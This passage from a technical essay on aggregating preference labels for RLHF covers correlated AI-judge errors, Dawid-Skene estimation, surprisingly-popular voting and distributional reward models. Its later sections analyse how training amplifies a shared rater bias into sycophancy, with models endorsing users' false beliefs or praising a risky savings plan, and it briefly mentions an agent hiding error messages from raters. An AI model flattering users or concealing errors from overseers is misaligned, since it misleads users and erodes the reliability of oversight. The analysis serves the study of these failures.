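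Other panels have done better. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, combined 21 AI judges, many of which were the same models given different instructions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed every one of its members. Correlated errors limit how much voting helps, but voting can still help.

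Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above about 2.6. On the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

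Enlarging the panel made little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on three tasks of this kind and still found an effective number of only 2.0 to 2.2. Changing which models were on the panel helped more. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two, which made the panel's errors more varied and its majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. They helped because their mistakes differed from those of the stronger models, but choosing them required knowing the right answers.

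The effective number describes averages, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a limit for votes. In their model, each judge's decision depends on a common factor, such as how misleading the case is, and on an individual one. The two combine into a score that follows a bell curve, and the judge is wrong when the score passes a cut-off. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores and each judge is right with probability p above one half, the error of an endlessly large majority is

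Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is about 14%. An unlimited number of judges would remove less than a third of one judge's 20% error. The value of 0.6 is close to the average that Li and Hai measured between openly available models from different families, using four tasks with known answers.

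Human raters may be more varied than AI judges. Using the same 1,000 pairs and two similar sets, Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges provide. But the estimate counts a label as an error when it differs from the majority of the 100 human annotators. If most people make a mistake on an item, the method treats their answer as right and the few who avoided the mistake as wrong. It therefore cannot detect mistakes made by the majority, which are the errors that matter most for training on human feedback.

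### Why votes alone cannot reveal a shared error

In the savings case, 60% of raters vote for A. One explanation is that A is better and each rater is right with probability 0.6. Another is that B is better and each rater is right with probability 0.4. Under either explanation, the probability of any particular sequence of n votes with k for A is

0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Both explanations predict every possible set of votes equally well, so no set of votes can favour one over the other. Ten thousand more raters would make the 60% estimate very precise but wouldn't help determine which reply is better.

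No rule that uses only the votes can get around this. If such a rule picks A with probability x under one explanation, it does so under the other too, because the votes follow the same pattern under both. The rule is then right with probability x if A is better and 1 − x if B is better, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both cases. To do better than majority vote, a rule needs another assumption or more information.

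Even when raters all agree, their verdicts alone do not show whether they are right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make this point about AI advisers in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If the advisers are independent and each is right with probability p, a unanimous group of K is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ). For five advisers, that is 99.9% when p = 0.8 and 1.4% when p = 0.3. Using this formula requires knowing p, which the unanimous vote does not provide.

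Developers who train on majority labels in effect choose the first explanation. This is often reasonable, because people are right about most ordinary questions. But that belief rests on experience with people and the subject, and it may be wrong for particular kinds of reply.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a related result about working out what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner P, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour, P(R).

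For any planner P, we can define an opposite planner −P, which treats each reward function as P would treat its negative: (−P)(R) = P(−R). It follows that

(−P)(−R) = P(R)

A person who wants something and pursues it fairly well therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and pursues it equally badly. An observer couldn't tell them apart even by knowing what each would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner.

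When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor, but it does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the two explanations are about equally simple. One of the simplest explanations is that people want exactly what they do, which would make mistakes impossible. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that gives a favoured explanation a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that realistic accounts of human biases are more complex than these degenerate ones, but their arguments for this are informal.

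They conclude that what people want cannot be inferred from observation alone, without "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. Developers who treat Bradley-Terry scores as measures of quality make one such assumption, that raters choose the better reply more often than the worse one.

Nobody seriously believes that raters want bad advice and are hopeless at getting it. That is a sound reason to reject a complete reversal, and people make such judgements about each other all the time. But the savings case requires a reversal on only one kind of item. Raters may want good advice and usually recognise it, except when a reply is warm and the danger is unstated. Ruling that out takes specific knowledge of how people respond to warm replies, not just general trust in their good sense.

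### Whether it is enough to flag the biased cases

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, argues that if raters are reliable on most items, finding out where they are unreliable is enough to solve the problem. In its model, a share α of contexts is "hard", and there are two possible worlds, + and −, with opposite best actions on the hard contexts. A label on a hard context favours the better action with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. Labels on other contexts are coin flips. The learner has to work out which world it is in.

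Gaikwad then adds a "calibration oracle", which tells the learner which contexts are hard but nothing else. The learner collects labels on flagged contexts, notes each time whether the label favoured the better action, and takes a majority. Let γ be the loss from acting on the wrong world and η the expected loss the developer will accept. According to the paper, the learner needs

ln(γ/η) / (2ε²)

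labels on flagged contexts, and has to look through 1/α times as many contexts to find them. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, cutting the expected loss to a tenth of γ would take about 115 labels and 2,300 contexts.

The weak point is the note about whether each label favoured the better action, because the learner sees only a vote for one action or the other and does not know which is better. The table shows the labels as votes. It covers a hard context in which action 1 is better in world + and action 2 is better in world −.

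| | World + | World − |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| Probability of a vote for the better action | ½ + ε | ½ − ε |
| Probability of a vote for action 1 | ½ + ε | ½ + ε |
| Probability of a vote for action 2 | ½ − ε | ½ − ε |

The learner can observe only the last two rows, which are the same in both worlds; the first two rows differ. With ε = 0.1, these worlds are the savings pair from earlier. The 115 labels would contain about 69 votes for action 1 in either world, and the learner could not determine from the flag whether to follow those votes or reverse them. The theorem therefore fails for the labels as the paper defines them.

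The paper's other main result, a lower limit on the learner's loss, is too low for the same reason. In the two-action case, the loss in the worse of the two worlds can never fall below γ/2, which is what a coin toss achieves, however many labels the learner has. The paper's limit shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, so it leaves open the possibility that enough labels could solve the problem even without a flag.

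The proof works if labels favour the better action with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. Votes for action 1 would then be more common in world + than in world −, so counting them would show which action is better. But those raters would be right more often than not, so an ordinary majority vote would succeed. The method would also work if the developer knew that raters on the flagged contexts were usually wrong, since the developer could choose the less popular action. In both cases the developer needs to know the direction of the bias as well as its location.

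Gaikwad comes close to supplying this in a later passage, which recommends estimating the bias from "held-out adjudicated comparisons", cases where someone has established the right answer separately. The developer can then see whether each vote was right. Without that outside check, no number of votes could expose an error the raters share. With it, about 115 adjudicated comparisons would be enough to detect the error when ε = 0.1, and about 13 would be enough for a stronger error, when ε = 0.3.

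Finding the hard contexts is also a problem. One of Gaikwad's suggested detectors trains two preference models on different parts of the data and flags the contexts where their predictions diverge. If raters make the same mistake throughout the data, both models will learn it and their predictions will match, so the detector won't flag those contexts.

A developer who has measured a bias can sometimes correct for it on new items. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* describes a study in which Whalen and Yeung asked people to forecast how much money various films would make. The average forecast was too low for every film, and raising the averages for other films to compensate made them considerably more accurate. The correction worked because box-office results had revealed the direction of the error and because that direction was the same across films. Raters'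 preference for warm replies may cause less consistent errors. Sometimes the warmer reply is better, and a developer who reversed every judgment in its favour would get those cases wrong.

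## Aggregation methods that can overrule a mistaken majority

Votes on a single pair of replies cannot show whether the majority is right, so a rule that sometimes picks the minority's choice needs other information. This could be the raters' record on other items, their responses to questions with known answers, or their guesses about how other people will vote. Developers can also give raters a different task, or keep the full range of opinions instead of reducing it to one verdict.

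### Estimating how often each rater is wrong

People who compile patients' records make mistakes, and often nobody can check the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway. Their method uses the pattern of agreement between raters over many items, so the developer has to know which rater gave which label. It works like this:

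1. Choose a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Statisticians call this the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The full version estimates separate error rates for each possible true answer, so it can represent a rater who often passes harmful replies but rarely flags safe ones. It assumes that raters label independently of one another once the true answer is fixed, as *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

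Suppose that five raters each judge ten pairs of replies. Two careful raters always choose the better reply, and three hasty ones choose it on six pairs out of ten. At first, let the hasty raters' mistakes be scattered: on nine pairs only one of them is wrong, and on the tenth all three are wrong by coincidence. The majority is then right on nine pairs. Compared with the majority verdicts, the careful raters look 90% accurate and the hasty ones 70%. If both answers to the tenth pair were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the careful raters are right about it is

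(0.9² × 0.3³) / (0.9² × 0.3³ + 0.1² × 0.7³) = 0.86

After another round the estimated accuracies are 98% and 61%, and this probability rises to 99.9%. Two raters have overruled three, and correctly.

In another case, everyone's accuracy stays the same, but the hasty raters all make their mistakes on the same four pairs, perhaps those where the worse reply is warm.

| | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistakes |
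|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of careful raters | 100% | 100% |
| True accuracy of hasty raters | 60% | 60% |
| Majority verdicts that are right | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| First estimate for careful raters | 90% | 60% |
| First estimate for hasty raters | 70% | 100% |
| Final labels that are right | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When hasty raters make the same mistakes, the method ranks the raters in the wrong order, and further rounds don't change the ranking. The hasty raters always agree with one another, so they look perfect, and the careful raters look unreliable because they dissent.

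EM can get stuck on a poor solution, and *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) shows that a calculated starting point works better than a random one. But a better starting point would not correct the labels in the example. Under the method's assumptions, the wrong explanation fits the votes about 840 times better than the right one, because three raters are much more likely to agree by being correct than by independently making the same mistakes.

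The method can also reverse the answers for a whole dataset, because the votes fit a full set of answers and its opposite equally well. Starting from the majority verdicts favours the version in which raters are mostly right. If a large dataset contained only pairs like the savings one, and five raters were each right 40% of the time, the method would estimate each rater's accuracy at about 60% and, like a majority vote, mislabel about 68% of the pairs.

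*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, a 2026 paper on classifying shop products, tested Dawid and Skene's method in simulations where its assumptions held. The method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. Its advantage was larger, between 8.7 and 10.8 points, when the simulated raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Raters who overlook harm also miss positive cases, but the simulated raters missed different cases at random.

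Aggregation helps much less when judges' errors are correlated. Kohli's panels of nine AI judges were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges with the same error rates would have been. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. Newer methods try to model the dependence between errors. *JABER* (2026), for example, treats a correct label and a shared bias as alternative explanations of agreement, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive. It still needs assumptions about how shared bias behaves, or judgements from a source without that bias, to tell the two apart.

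### Scoring raters on questions with known answers

Developers can break the symmetry between a set of answers and its reverse by including some items whose answers they have established separately. They score each rater on these and give the rater's votes a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the rater's accuracy. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that for two options no rule using the same information has a higher expected accuracy, provided that errors are independent given the truth. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The expert then outvotes two such raters, and the panel is right 90% of the time instead of 79.2%.

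A rater with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. In principle, this corrects even an error that every rater shares. But p must be the rater's accuracy on the kind of item being judged. The earlier raters were right on 80% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. If the developer tests them only on easy items, each vote gets a weight of 1.39, and the result is an ordinary majority vote. With five raters, that vote is wrong on 84% of the hard items. If the developer tests them on hard items instead, each vote gets a weight of −0.85, which reverses the verdicts and makes 84% of them right. If the developer also reversed the verdicts on easy items, only 6% of those would be right. The developer therefore needs known answers to hard items and a way to recognise other hard items.

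Known answers can also help Dawid and Skene's method overrule a mistaken majority. In the example with shared mistakes, if the developer supplies the right answer to one of the four misleading pairs, the hasty raters still start with an estimated accuracy of 90%, against 70% for the careful ones, and the method keeps the wrong labels on the other three pairs. With two known answers, both groups start at 80%, and the probability that the careful raters are right about the remaining two pairs rises from 20% in the first round to 46%, 83% and 99% in the next three. Known answers to the six easy pairs would have no effect, because everyone gets those right.

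In practice, developers often use such questions to check effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a scheme in which annotators earn a bonus for doing well on them. They recommend "golden questions" that have the same format as ordinary ones and nearly certain answers. In one of their models, a rater pays attention to a share θ of the items and clicks at random on the rest. If attentive raters choose a reply with probability p*, this rater chooses it with probability

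θp* + (1 − θ)/2

When p* is 0.5, the result is 0.5 regardless of the rater's effort θ, so the question gives no information about effort. When p* is 1, the result rises from 0.5 to 1 as θ rises from 0 to 1, which is why nearly certain questions work best. In an experiment with paid participants, golden questions measured annotators' behavior better than conventional attention checks did.

In the savings pair, a conscientious rater could pass every golden question and still miss the unstated danger in A, because the questions test effort. If attentive raters choose A 60% of the time, the model treats that as ideal behaviour. The team also used a reward model to help choose the questions, but a reward model may have learned the same mistakes, so a developer who wants to find them needs correct answers from another source.

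The people who write the answer key can also overlook harms. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), testing raters against the designers' labels treats them as an extension of the designers' judgement. This makes sense if the aim is to apply a company's policy consistently. But if the researchers overlook a harm, raters who also overlook it will score higher.

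### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Developers can also use raters' predictions of one another's answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person which answer is right and what percentage of people will give each answer. The developer averages the predictions and picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

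In the savings case, 60% of raters choose A. If they predict on average that 75% will choose it, A falls 15 points short of the prediction. B wins because it gets 40% of the votes, 15 points more than the predicted 25%.

The reasoning depends on raters knowing roughly how people would vote if A were better and how they would vote if B were better. Suppose raters know that a warm reply like A gets 90% of the votes when it is better and 60% when it is not. A rater who thinks A is better with probability q will predict that it gets 60 + 30q percent of the votes, which is between 60% and 90% unless the rater is certain. An actual share of 60% is below all of these predictions, which indicates that B is better.

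These assumptions can produce the 75% in the example. Suppose raters start out thinking there is a 57% chance that A is better, and then each notices something that favours one of the replies. Those who vote for A now put the chance at about 67% and predict that A will get 80% of the votes. Those who vote for B put the chance at 25% and predict that A will get 67.5%. If 60% of raters vote for A and 40% vote for B, the average prediction is 75%.

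Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the right answer to a two-option question when the crowd is very large, people reason perfectly from their evidence, and they know how likely others are to see each kind of evidence. The pieces of evidence must also be independent given the truth. The team shows that asking people how confident they are isn't enough, using idealised versions of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

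| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical but the right answers differ, so only the predictions distinguish the cases. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec says the argument is roughly to give extra attention to people who expect to be in the minority.

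The team tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups of students and other volunteers judged 50 statements about state capitals, online workers answered 80 trivia questions, 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting.

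The rule reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but by only 14% for trivia, where most of the average predictions were close to an even split and so rarely changed the verdict. When applied to the dermatologists' judgments, it matched biopsy results better than the other methods did.

The art experiment most closely resembles the problem of missed harm. Experts know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to give an unfamiliar work a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly valuing it above $30,000, but the panel's majority vote had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by accepting a high price when about 25% of the panel voted for one. Safety raters who know that most replies are harmless may have a similar reason to approve a reply that is harmful in an unfamiliar way.

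The next table shows how much depends on the predictions. It uses invented figures for the savings pair, where B is better.

| Situation | Votes for A | A voters predict for A | B voters predict for A | Average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B voters expect to lose | 60% | 80% | 67.5% | 75% | B |
| B voters expect to win | 60% | 70% | 40% | 58% | A |
| Everyone guesses an even split | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | A |
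| Nobody sees the harm | 100% | 90% | None | 90% | A |

If B voters assume that others will see the danger too, A gets slightly more votes than expected and wins. When A voters predict that A will get 70% of the vote, the rule chooses B only if B voters predict more than 45% for A. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out to MIT News that if nobody can guess how others will vote, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. The rule also can't correct the majority if nobody sees the harm, because it relies on an informed minority.

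Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule finds the answer best supported by the evidence people have, which may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading. The rule could not help raters if an agent had removed every error message from the log they read.

The rule can also overrule a majority that is right. Suppose A is the better reply, but its supporters overestimate how many people agree with them. They predict 85%, the others predict 60%, and the average is again 75%. The rule then picks B. A developer who sees only A's 60% vote share and the 75% average prediction cannot tell this case from the original one without checking how well the raters understand each other. Raters might also give false predictions to help their favourite win. The team suggests paying them under a scoring system that rewards honest answers.

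The two-question format can be extended to tasks where raters rank several replies. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) develops versions that need only part of each person's ranking and part of their prediction, which would make the extra question less of a burden. But the rule is designed to find a fact that some people know and others don't. If raters all understand the risk to the savings and disagree about loyalty, there is no particular reason to think the surprisingly popular answer is right.

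### Replacing yes-or-no votes with comparisons

A yes-or-no safety label depends on both how harmful a reply seems to a rater and how much harm that rater will tolerate. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) describes this tolerance as a personal threshold. Suppose three raters all see the harm in one reply as 4 and in another as 6, but have thresholds of 3, 5 and 7. The strictest rater flags both replies, the next flags only the second, and the most lenient flags neither. If the developer instead asks which reply is more harmful, all three choose the second.

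Yes-or-no labels from a few raters are not enough to tell whether raters' thresholds for harm are the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied labels for hateful and offensive posts and found that three annotators per post were too few to distinguish differences in threshold from noise.

To turn comparisons into scores, Narimanzadeh and colleagues use the Elo system, which chess players use for their rankings. Every item starts with the same rating. For items A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

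E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. After each comparison, A's rating changes by k(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and k sets the size of the adjustment. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If both ratings start at zero and k is 32, the winner of the first comparison gains 16 points. Beating the same opponent again would add only 14.5, because that result is less surprising.

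In simulations, pairwise comparisons usually gave more accurate labels than majority votes from three raters per item, and they were less affected by raters who answered at random. The number of comparisons needed grew roughly as N log N for N items. Doubling a set of 1,000 items would require about 2.2 times as many comparisons, whereas the number of possible pairs would quadruple.

These simulations define the truth as the average rater's perception, so an ordinary shared error counts as correct. The researchers also simulated a bias that the developer wants to exclude, and explained that neither method removes it and that majority voting can amplify it. To see why, suppose a warm tone lowers the more harmful reply's apparent harm from 6 to 2.5 for all three raters above. They will all say that the other reply is worse, whatever their thresholds.

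Comparisons also don't record whether either reply is acceptable. Narimanzadeh and colleagues label items by whether their rating is above or below the average. This would mark some replies as harmful even in a batch where nearly all are safe, and would pass some replies in a batch of dangerous ones. A developer who needs a safety limit has to set it another way.

Preference training already relies mostly on comparisons, so the method can help more with safety labels than with the savings pair. It also can only choose among the available replies, so if both praise the savings plan, no way of counting votes will produce a warning. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured a similar limit for AI models that answered each question 16 times. Majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and when it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases.

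### Keeping the spread of opinion in the reward model

A standard reward model gives each reply one score, which doesn't show whether raters agreed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) instead estimates a range of possible scores for each reply. The paper studies "hidden context", meaning anything that influences raters' judgements but is missing from the data, such as their values or what they take "helpful" to mean.

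The spread has to come from comparisons. A simple way to estimate it is to give each reply an average score μ and a standard deviation s, and assume that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve. Suppose A's average is 2 points higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 99.8% of the time. If A's is 3, it wins only 74% of the time. A reply that divides people therefore loses fairly often even to much weaker ones, and this pattern over many comparisons indicates how large its spread is. A single 60-to-40 split does not, because a small lead with little spread could produce the same result as a bigger lead with more.

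Once developers know the spread, they can choose replies more cautiously. In the invented figures below, raters score the savings replies from 0 to 10.

| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Average | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Reply B | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 4 |

Reply A has the higher average score, but a developer who compares the 20th percentiles, the scores that 80% of raters meet or exceed, will choose reply B. This method protects people for whom A would be very bad, and it suits cases where raters understand the replies but have different values. It does not require anyone to decide that the majority is mistaken.

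Scoring responses by a low percentile also gives weight to a minority that is wrong. If 30% of raters believe a false rumour about a vaccine and give accurate advice a score of 1, the 20th percentile for that advice is also 1. Training could then favour a vague reply that offends nobody. The spread of scores shows that raters disagree, but the developer still has to find out why.

A shared error may produce no spread in the scores. If every rater misses the danger and gives A a 9, the 20th percentile of its scores is 9. Even if 10% of raters notice the danger and give A a 1, the 20th percentile stays at 9. The developer could use the 5th percentile instead, but that would give careless ratings and unusual tastes more influence. The researchers link hidden context to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They leave open when their method estimates the spread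 accurately.

### Tests on preference and harm labels

Few studies have tested these methods on the labels used to train chatbots, partly because public datasets rarely include several ratings of the same item. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used two datasets that do. They took 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators from MultiPref and 11,824 comparisons with six annotator positions from part of HelpSteer2. The researchers estimated annotators' reliability and the true preferences with a version of Dawid and Skene's method, removed ties, and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed.

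On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12.3% under ordinary aggregation to 29.0%. A Llama model trained on the new labels by direct preference optimisation had a length-adjusted win rate of 38.3% against an older GPT-4 model, up from 35.6%. On a harder benchmark, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about gave smaller gains of 0.5 and 1.5 points.

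HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person. Most results on this dataset improved too. Different people may have filled the same position, so part of the benefit probably came from removing or discounting disputed pairs, which doesn't require knowing which annotators are reliable.

The study covered only ratings of helpfulness and did not check the new labels against an independent standard. Its weighting would also strengthen a mistake that all the annotators make. Under the formula the researchers chose, with its scaling coefficient set to 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if all five annotators agree and 0.51 if equally reliable annotators split three to two. If all five prefer praise to a necessary warning, that pair has about 1.7 times as much influence as the disputed one.

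Ai and colleagues tested related methods on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, using four AI models as raters. Majority vote matched the dataset's preferred reply 72.2% of the time. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, as estimated from the models' agreement with one another, raised this to 73.7%. On a set of multiple-choice questions that at least two models had answered with the same wrong option, the weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, which is about what random guessing achieves with four options.

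In a simulation with four raters and two options, their version of the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for majority vote. But they calculated each rater's predictions of the others' votes from patterns in the answers, so the predictions added no new information. Neither study tested labels of harm or asked people to predict how others would vote. Prelec and colleagues did collect such predictions from dermatologists judging skin lesions, and biopsies had already established the right answers. But the dermatologists were diagnosing photographs, not judging whether a chatbot's advice might harm someone.

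## How training strengthens a mistake that raters share

In the savings case, a 60% preference gives reply A, which praises the plan, a lead of ln(1.5), or 0.405 points, over reply B. Training can turn this narrow lead into near-certainty, because the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β). Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model and more optimisation pressure. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and nothing else, the odds of A over B after training are

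exp(0.405t) = 1.5ᵗ

At t = 1 the policy matches the raters' split between A and B. At t = 10 it writes A 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer B. The table also shows the results when the developer gives each pair to a panel and trains on the majority label. The panel results assume a large dataset of similar pairs, so that the reward model learns how often panels prefer the reply that resembles A.

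| Label used in training | Reward gap | A at t = 1 | A at t = 5 | A at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's own choice | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| Majority of three | 0.61 | 65% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.77 | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Majority of eleven | 1.12 | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

If the developer keeps every rating, collecting more of them only makes the wrong reward more precise. The gap stays at 0.405, while its standard error falls from about 0.20 with 100 ratings to 0.02 with 10,000. If the developer takes a vote first, the gap grows, and a panel of five brings the policy to 98% at t = 5 instead of t = 10.

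Voting also widens the gaps that favor the better reply. When 80% of raters choose the better reply, taking the majority vote of five raters widens the gap from 1.39 to 2.79. Most gaps roughly double, so doubling β as well would undo much of the effect.

The outcome also depends on the starting model. If the model initially writes A only 5% of the time, A's share rises to 29% at t = 5 and 75% at t = 10. If the model never writes anything like A, reweighting cannot introduce it.

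Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that even a bias few people would notice can grow this way. With the 53-to-47 split from the earlier example of raters under strain, the policy would choose the favoured reply 77% of the time at t = 10.

The same process also strengthens good judgements. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats RLHF as this kind of exponential reweighting. It finds that reweighting improves results when the reward matches true quality, but can magnify the error when the reward does not.

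### When agreement earns more reward than correction

A real model can write many flattering replies and many honest ones, with a range of scores in each group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training shifts a policy from one group to the other. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let A(y) be 1 if reply y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, training changes the share of endorsing replies by

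Cov(A, exp(t·r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when endorsing replies tend to have larger values of exp(t·r), and Z is the average of exp(t·r). Both are calculated over the replies that the starting model writes. An equivalent version is easier to use:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the formula, p is the initial share of replies that endorse the belief, m₁ is the average of exp(t·r) among those replies, and m₀ is the average among the rest. At t = 5, with the reward for B set to zero, m₁ is 7.59, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.30. A's share rises by 0.25 × 6.59/4.30, or 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%. The formula also covers other unwanted behaviour, such as praising the savings plan.

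The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model nearly always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the facts is largely protected. This holds under moderate pressure, but enough pressure can overcome the protection, as it did for the policy that began at 5% and ended at 75%.

Under weak pressure, whether flattery spreads depends only on whether flattering replies score higher on average than honest ones. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring replies dominate. Suppose every honest reply scores 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3. If the two kinds start out equally common, the share of flattering replies falls to 45% at a pressure of t = 0.5 but rises to 85% at t = 2. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would conclude that training reduces flattery.

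### From raters' votes to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues then ask what raters must do for flattery to earn the higher average reward. Only comparisons between an endorsing reply and a correcting one matter, because a comparison between two endorsing replies says nothing about how the groups compare. For each such mixed pair, let P be the proportion of raters who prefer the endorsing reply. The bias statistic is

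B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the developer has unlimited data, B equals the difference in average reward between the two groups. For the savings pair, B is 0.405.

Raters can prefer flattery in most comparisons and still produce a negative B. Suppose that nine flattering replies in ten are subtle and win 60% of their comparisons with honest replies, while the tenth is so blatant that it wins only 1%. Flattering replies then win 54% of the time overall. But the rare heavy defeats count for a lot on the log-odds scale:

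B = 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09

Raters' dislike of blatant flattery therefore makes the average reward for flattery lower than the average for honesty. This gives little protection, because training can drop the blatant replies and keep the subtle ones. In this example, flattery declines only while t is below about 0.1. By t = 5 it has risen from 50% of replies to 87%, and almost none of it is blatant.

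Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Raters might prefer one reply to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which B is positive but the fitted reward still favours correction. They also prove that the reward must favour endorsement if B is greater than ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the model's average error in predicting the votes on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted proportions lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points gives a threshold of 0.22, which the savings gap exceeds. An error of five points raises the threshold to 0.56, above the gap, so the guarantee no longer applies.

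Raters may favour responses that agree with the user, whether the user exaggerates a risk or denies it. A reward model can therefore learn to score agreement highly even when the dataset has equal numbers of prompts from each kind of user.

### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, or challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

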